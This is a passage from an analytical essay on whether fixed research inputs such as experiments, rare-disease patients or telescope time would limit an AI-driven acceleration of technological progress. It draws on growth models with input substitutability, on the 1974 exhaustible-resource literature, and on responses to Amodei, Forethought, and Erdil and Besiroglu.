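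Companies can repeatedly improve a model without redoing the long initial training run, either through post-training, which is further training after that run, or by giving the model better tools. Each round of improvement is then shorter, but the gains may shrink after a few rounds because they all build on the same original model. If they do, the pace of progress again depends on how long a new initial run takes.

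More efficient training can also shorten the run. If software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months and all of the gain goes into saving time, a 13-week run could become a one-week run in about 17 months, but the model would be no better than today's. If a company split each gain equally between shorter runs and better models, it would reach one-week runs after about 33 months, and each run would do as much training as 13 of today's. Faster AI research would bring both dates forward. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer better models, so they may use less of the gain to save time than either calculation assumes.

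Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much time-intensive processes could hold back AI progress. That gap affects their own calculation of a tenfold acceleration. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every 14 days. If the main feedback still came from three-month runs, software would have to improve about 100-fold between runs. This is possible if small experiments can reliably predict what works at full scale, since AI researchers could then test thousands of ideas while they wait. The evidence on that is mixed, and without such predictions, the ideas would have to wait for the next run.

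Measuring growth alone would be a slow way to find out whether progress is heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of an AI system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Growth that continued in this way would never reach a singularity, though it looks headed for one. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady growth in the version of their model without a delay. The observer sees every improvement and knows in advance how large each one is and how often they initially arrive. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs about 6.6 months of data, and on average ten months then remain before the singularity. If each one doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs about 17 months of data, and fewer than two months remain.

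For this reason Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training run and reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A company knows how long its last few rounds took, and a steady fall in those times would be visible before anyone could infer an explosion from its models' capabilities.

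## Getting more from an input whose quantity cannot grow

So far a fixed supply of experiments, X, has meant a fixed ceiling on research effort. But researchers can also learn more from each experiment. Economists call this input-augmenting progress: technical progress that gets more out of each unit of an input without adding units. Let B be the research that one unit of X yields, with B = 1 today. The research function then contains B·X in place of X, and the ceiling becomes

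(1−a)^(σ/(σ−1))·B·X

Doubling B raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling X would. If B grows at a steady rate b, a fixed X has the same effect as an X that grows at the exogenous rate b, and technology growth settles at λb/β instead of falling towards zero. The dispute is then about whether research can keep raising B, and how fast.

The 2,000 people with a rare disease can fill ten trials of 200 patients each. Trials need that many patients partly because outcomes would vary even without the drug, which makes its effect harder to detect. If an AI system can predict from patients' records how they would have fared without the drug, statisticians can subtract the predictions from the actual outcomes. The number of patients needed is then multiplied by 1−r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With r = 0.7, a trial needs about 100 patients, so the 2,000 people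 can fill nearly 20 trials. With r = 0.9, a trial needs 38 patients, so they can fill 52.

The elasticity σ already covers some of the ways to get more from a fixed number of experiments. A laboratory that uses existing methods to plan each experiment more carefully is replacing experiments with thinking, and σ measures how well that works. B rises only when someone invents a method or instrument that gets more from an experiment for the same amount of thinking. So the claim that AI would plan experiments better is mostly a claim that σ is high, and a forecaster who also raises B because of it counts the same gain twice.

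### When better technology raises the yield

Suppose each 1% improvement in technology raises the yield of an experiment by θ%, so that B = A^θ. When thinking is abundant, research effort is proportional to A^θ, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λθ−β). (Trammell's limit on parallel work leads to the same exponent.) The table assumes σ = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, with X fixed and technology initially growing 4% a year.

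| θ | Technology after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Fades |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | Fades more slowly |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | Steady |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | – | Accelerates |

Growth lasts only if θ is at least β/λ. For AI software, estimates of λ/β run from 1.2 to 1.9, so θ must be at least 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the estimate. For the whole economy, λ/β is about 1/3, so θ must be at least 3, which means that each doubling of technology must make experiments at least eight times as informative.

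The third row applies only if θ equals β/λ exactly. Groth and Schou (2002) object to standard growth models on similar grounds, calling them "knife-edge" because steady growth in them depends on exactly constant returns to the inputs that people can produce. When technology itself drives B, growth is much more likely to fade or accelerate than to stay steady.

### The oil models of 1974

Economists worked through the same problem for natural resources. Joseph Stiglitz, in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (1974), calls it an old idea that limited resources limit growth. People worried about land in Malthus's time and about oil by the 1970s. Stiglitz, Robert Solow, and the team of Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal all published models in 1974 of an economy that depends on a finite stock.

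Oil is a harder case than telescope time because burning it uses up the stock, while a telescope supplies new hours every year. If machines are poor substitutes for oil (σ below 1) and technology stands still, a barrel yields at most some amount m of output, however many machines people build. A stock of S barrels then yields at most m·S over the whole future, so annual output must eventually shrink towards zero. Dasgupta and Heal identified this case, in which a finite and essential resource ends growth. If σ is above 1, machines can replace oil entirely, and the finite stock no longer ends growth.

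Solow studied the borderline case, σ = 1, where output is K^α·E^γ, K is the stock of machines and E is the amount of the resource people use each year. If people add the same number of machines every year and keep output constant, resource use falls in proportion to K^(−α/γ), and total use over all time is finite only if α is larger than γ. So with a constant population and machines that don't wear out, people can keep consumption constant forever without new technology if machinery earns a larger share of income than the resource. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, doubling the number of machines cuts the resource needed to 1/64 of its previous level.

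Resource-saving progress can sustain output even when σ is below 1. If the yield of a barrel rises at rate b, people can keep output constant while using b% less oil each year. With b = 2% and a stock of 1,000 barrels, they can use 20 barrels in the first year and about 10 in the 35th, and never run out. Without progress, using 20 barrels a year would empty the stock in 50 years. Output can also grow forever at any rate below b if people use less oil at the start.

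Stiglitz lists three forces that offset resource limits: technical change, the substitution of machinery for resources, and returns to scale. In the Cobb–Douglas version of his model, consumption per person can be sustained if the rate of technical progress is at least population growth multiplied by the resource's share of income. With a share of 5% and population growth of 1% a year, the required rate is 0.05% a year, which almost any modern economy exceeds.

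Groth and Schou point out, however, that growth in this model relies on technical progress that comes from outside it. Assuming resource-saving progress seems reasonable for oil, because engineers can design a more efficient engine without using much oil. The assumption is riskier for research, because researchers may need the scarce experiments to invent better ones.

A few research inputs can be used up, like oil. Some tests destroy the sample, and nobody can replace a rock from a site that no longer exists. It may then be best to wait for B to rise before testing. NASA kept some of the Apollo missions' lunar samples sealed for about 50 years so that scientists with better instruments could study them.

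### The case that thinking finds a way round

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known version of the optimistic argument. It lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects these to hold AI back heavily at first, but he argues that intelligence will get around most of them over time, though never around physical laws. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

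His most useful evidence concerns methods. He attributes much of the progress in biology to a small number of discoveries, many of them tools for measuring or altering cells. Such discoveries increase B, and he argues that researchers could have made some of them much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took about 25 years to see that they could use the system to edit genes. If missing insight caused most of that delay, abundant thinking could raise B quickly. But CRISPR is a favourable example, and a list of successes leaves out the methods that had to wait for a material or a measurement.

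According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results in detail. AI researchers could also reanalyse existing data, and simulations could replace many experiments in fields such as materials science and the study of how drugs move through the body.

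How much this has to achieve depends on σ. The paper calculates that a century of technological progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. It expects cognitive labour to grow ten-million-fold even on conservative assumptions, which is more than enough under its Cobb–Douglas formula. But with σ = 0.5 and the paper's weight of 0.7 on thinking, research effort cannot exceed 3.3·B·X, however much cognitive labour grows. To reach 600, B·X has to rise about 180-fold in ten years, or 68% a year. If laboratories build ten times as much equipment, each unit still has to yield 18 times as much research. I wouldn't rule that out in a decade of superhuman experimental design, but the Cobb–Douglas formula hides how much the forecast depends on it.

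A footnote in the paper gives a less generous formula, in which the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Under this formula, increasing research effort ten-million-fold speeds up growth about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. According to the footnote, the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear on this assumption.

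The paper also argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so medicine and particle physics could stall while mathematics, computer science and computational biology supplied the century of progress. This works for counting discoveries but less well for living standards, because fast-improving sectors tend to shrink as a share of the economy.

In AI research, B can be expected to rise if, as Forethought argues, the scarce input is the number of experiments rather than computing power itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This means θ = 1, which is above the threshold if λ/β is above 1, and low substitutability would then not prevent acceleration. The argument fails if the useful experiments are those on the newest and largest models, because companies use efficiency gains to make those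 models better, so an experiment near the frontier takes as much computing power as before.

Forethought replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments, and that AI can improve by several routes, only one of which has to avoid the bottleneck. It also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that guess is right, the ceiling of 2 in the σ = 0.5 example is too low. But the survey is weak evidence, because it had only eight respondents and they were judging a hypothetical company.

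### Why the yield may stop rising

Suppose one of 1,024 vials contains a contaminant, and a test on any sample shows whether the contaminant is present. Testing the vials one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A chemist can instead number the vials from 0 to 1,023 in binary and prepare ten pools, one for each binary digit. The chemist adds a drop from a vial to a pool if that digit of the vial's number is 1. Ten tests, all run on the same afternoon, then give the binary digits of the contaminated vial's number.

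Thinking has raised the yield of a test about 50-fold but cannot raise it further. Nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations, too few to tell 1,024 vials apart, so no design can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests. To do better, the chemist needs a test with more than two possible results or other information about the vials. If the supplier's records narrow the search to 16 vials, four tests are enough.

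DeBardeleben accepts that AI may extract far more from existing data than people do, but notes that no model can use a measurement nobody has made. He also argues that a validated simulation makes experiments more valuable, because it rules out weak candidates beforehand and because researchers need measurements to know where to trust it.

Getting more research from an experiment also doesn't shorten it. A five-year follow-up that tracks a thousand signs in each patient instead of one produces far more research, but the five-year survival figures still take five years. Accelerated tests and surrogate endpoints can avoid some waits, but they risk giving wrong answers.

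The most serious difficulty is that developing new methods may also require the scarce experiments. Suppose B follows its own idea equation, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and initially grows 10% a year. If method research runs on experiments, better methods help to find new ones, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. B reaches about 1.7 after ten years and only 3.3 after fifty. If method research needs only thinking, and thinking grows 30% a year, B keeps growing at about 10% a year and passes 100 within fifty years.

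Some of these methods come from thinking alone, as the binary pools did, but others need experiments. Showing that a blood test predicts survival, for example, requires waiting to see who survives. I suspect that fields with cheap, quick experiments will find new methods easily, and that the fields that most need a higher B will have the hardest time raising it, because their experiments are slow.

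### Whether a hard bottleneck would already have shown itself

In the comments on Forethought's note, a reader argues that if σ were as low as 0.5, AI companies should have hit the bottleneck long ago. The reader estimates that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, while research labour had grown by three or four. Computing power per unit of labour therefore rose something like 30,000-fold. If the two inputs were in balance in 2012, an extra 1% of computing power should now add about 0.00003% to research effort, and nobody should want to pay for it. If they are in balance today, extra researchers should have added just as little in 2012, and neither conclusion seems true.

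Price changes can't explain so large a rise in computing power per unit of labour. Companies choose how many chips to buy and how many people to hire, so their choices could keep the two near balance as prices changed. But at σ = 0.5, the ratio of two inputs rises only with the square root of their relative price. For companies to choose 30,000 times as much computing power per unit of labour, computing power would have to become about a billion times cheaper relative to wages, and nothing like that has happened.

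Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, finds the argument compelling against the simple model, and it moves him further towards a σ above 0.83. He thinks it has less force if X counts only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. Suppose each of these uses 1% of the largest run's computing power. The number a company can run has probably not grown much, and may have shrunk, because the largest runs have grown at least as fast as companies' total computing power. Meanwhile, he guesses that effective research labour has grown about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and a fall in average quality. At σ = 0.71, a tenfold rise in labour with X constant multiplies research effort by 2.4, and another 1% of labour still adds about 0.28% to research effort. Researchers would be worth less than before but still worth hiring, which roughly matches how companies behave.

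Davidson in effect replies that B fell, because each chip produced fewer relevant experiments as models grew, and that this nearly cancelled the growth in chips. Another commenter suggests that better tools made researchers more productive instead, as laptops did. That would also be consistent with a low σ, but only if each researcher became thousands of times more productive, which is hard to believe.

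The same reader also suggests that if a company whose staff thought ten times more slowly would make progress about ten times more slowly, then staff who thought ten times faster should speed it up by a similar factor. The research function doesn't have this symmetry. At σ = 0.5, cutting thinking to a tenth of its present amount reduces research effort from 1 to 0.18, while ten times as much thinking raises it only to 1.82. For slower thinking to hurt this much and faster thinking to help this little, today's companies would have to be near the bend in the curve. That is odd but possible, since they pay heavily for both inputs.

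The history of AI research is therefore strong evidence against the combination of a low σ, raw computing power as the scarce input, and a constant yield per chip. It isn't evidence against large experiments being the scarce input. It also provides little evidence about medicine, where nobody has yet seen the ratio of thinking to patients change ten-thousand-fold.

### How near the limit lies

More generally, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop output from growing, but object that people who appeal to such limits rarely calculate how far away they are. For the whole economy, they consider land, energy and physical capital as possible limits. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and has room for nearly 70 times as much built-up land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold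 even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years.

They also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth accelerated about 30-fold after the agricultural era before a new bottleneck, population, appeared. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth accelerates tenfold again. After examining specific candidates for that bottleneck, they lower the figure and conclude that fixed inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth. The 40% figure is based on a single earlier bottleneck, so it deserves little weight either way.

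Better yields do little to delay a resource limit when an economy grows fast. An economy growing 30% a year reaches a limit that allows a 70-fold expansion after 16 years, or after 17 if people also learn to use the resource 2% more efficiently each year. With the same efficiency gains, an economy growing 2% a year would never reach the limit. To sustain 30% growth, efficiency, B, would have to rise 30% a year too.

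Physics often puts a maximum on B. An electric motor that already turns 90% of its power into motion can improve by only a ninth. An old light bulb gave about 15 lumens per watt and a good LED lamp gives about 150, but no source of white light can give much more than 350. Energy can still become more valuable if people find new uses for it, but the efficiency gains in each existing use are limited.

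Matter is more forgiving, because people can use it again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that covering 2% of the oceans with solar panels, at about 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt, would take 20 billion tons of copper. Known and estimated deposits come to about 6.6 billion. Thriftier panels, another metal or poorer ore could close a threefold gap, and the copper would still be there when the panels wore out. (The estimate treats all the sunlight as output. Panels that convert a fifth of it would need about a fifth of the copper, and deliver a fifth of the power.)

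Some research inputs have much less room than land or sunlight:

| Input | How far its quantity can grow | What could raise its yield |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up land | Nearly 70-fold | Taller buildings |
| Energy from sunlight | About 1,000-fold | More efficient machines, up to physical limits |
| Hours on one space telescope | 1.14-fold | Better instruments, on the next telescope |
| Patients with a rare disease, all already in trials | Not at all | Better predictions and measurements |

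Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint is fair when applied to people who warn that finite land or energy will soon stop the economy. It has less force for the last two rows, where the limit is close and easy to calculate. Optimists should also give a number, because their case depends on θ, the rate at which better technology makes experiments more informative, and nobody seems to have measured it for any field. One might make a first estimate from medical records by comparing how many patients it took to settle similar questions in 1990 and today.
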